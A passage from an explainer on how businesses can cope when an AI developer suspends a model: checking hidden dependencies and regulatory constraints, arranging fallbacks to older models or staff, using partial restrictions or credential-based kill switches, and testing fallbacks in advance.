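A hold also harms people who were using the model properly. After the Fable 5 order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that some businesses might not know they depended on the model, because a tool they had bought could call it under another name or switch to the newest version automatically. The firm's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says that before moving to an older model, a business should check whether its own validation rules, its promises to customers or industry regulations allow the change. A bank that took three months to approve one model can't responsibly rush the approval of its replacement.

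The usual solution is to arrange a fallback beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff, and having the contract require that a fallback be maintained. They would also let safety-critical customers keep the suspended model when others lose it. But in one of their hypothetical cases, these customers continue to receive the faulty answers, and in another, the developer allows no exceptions because attackers might break into the approved accounts. For a few uses, such as launching nuclear weapons, they think it may be wiser not to use an AI model at all than to rely on a fallback.

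A partial restriction does less damage than a full suspension if the fault is confined to one function or group of users. Customers can impose one too. Axios reports that MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a switch that can halt a single request, one agent or a company's whole account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. A hospital could use something similar to stop an agent from ordering drugs but let it keep booking appointments.

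A company can't rely on a switch or a fallback that no one has tested. Staff who have used a model for two years may have forgotten how to do the work without it, and an older model used as the fallback may reject requests written for the newer one. A company can find such problems by running on its fallback for an hour when demand is low.
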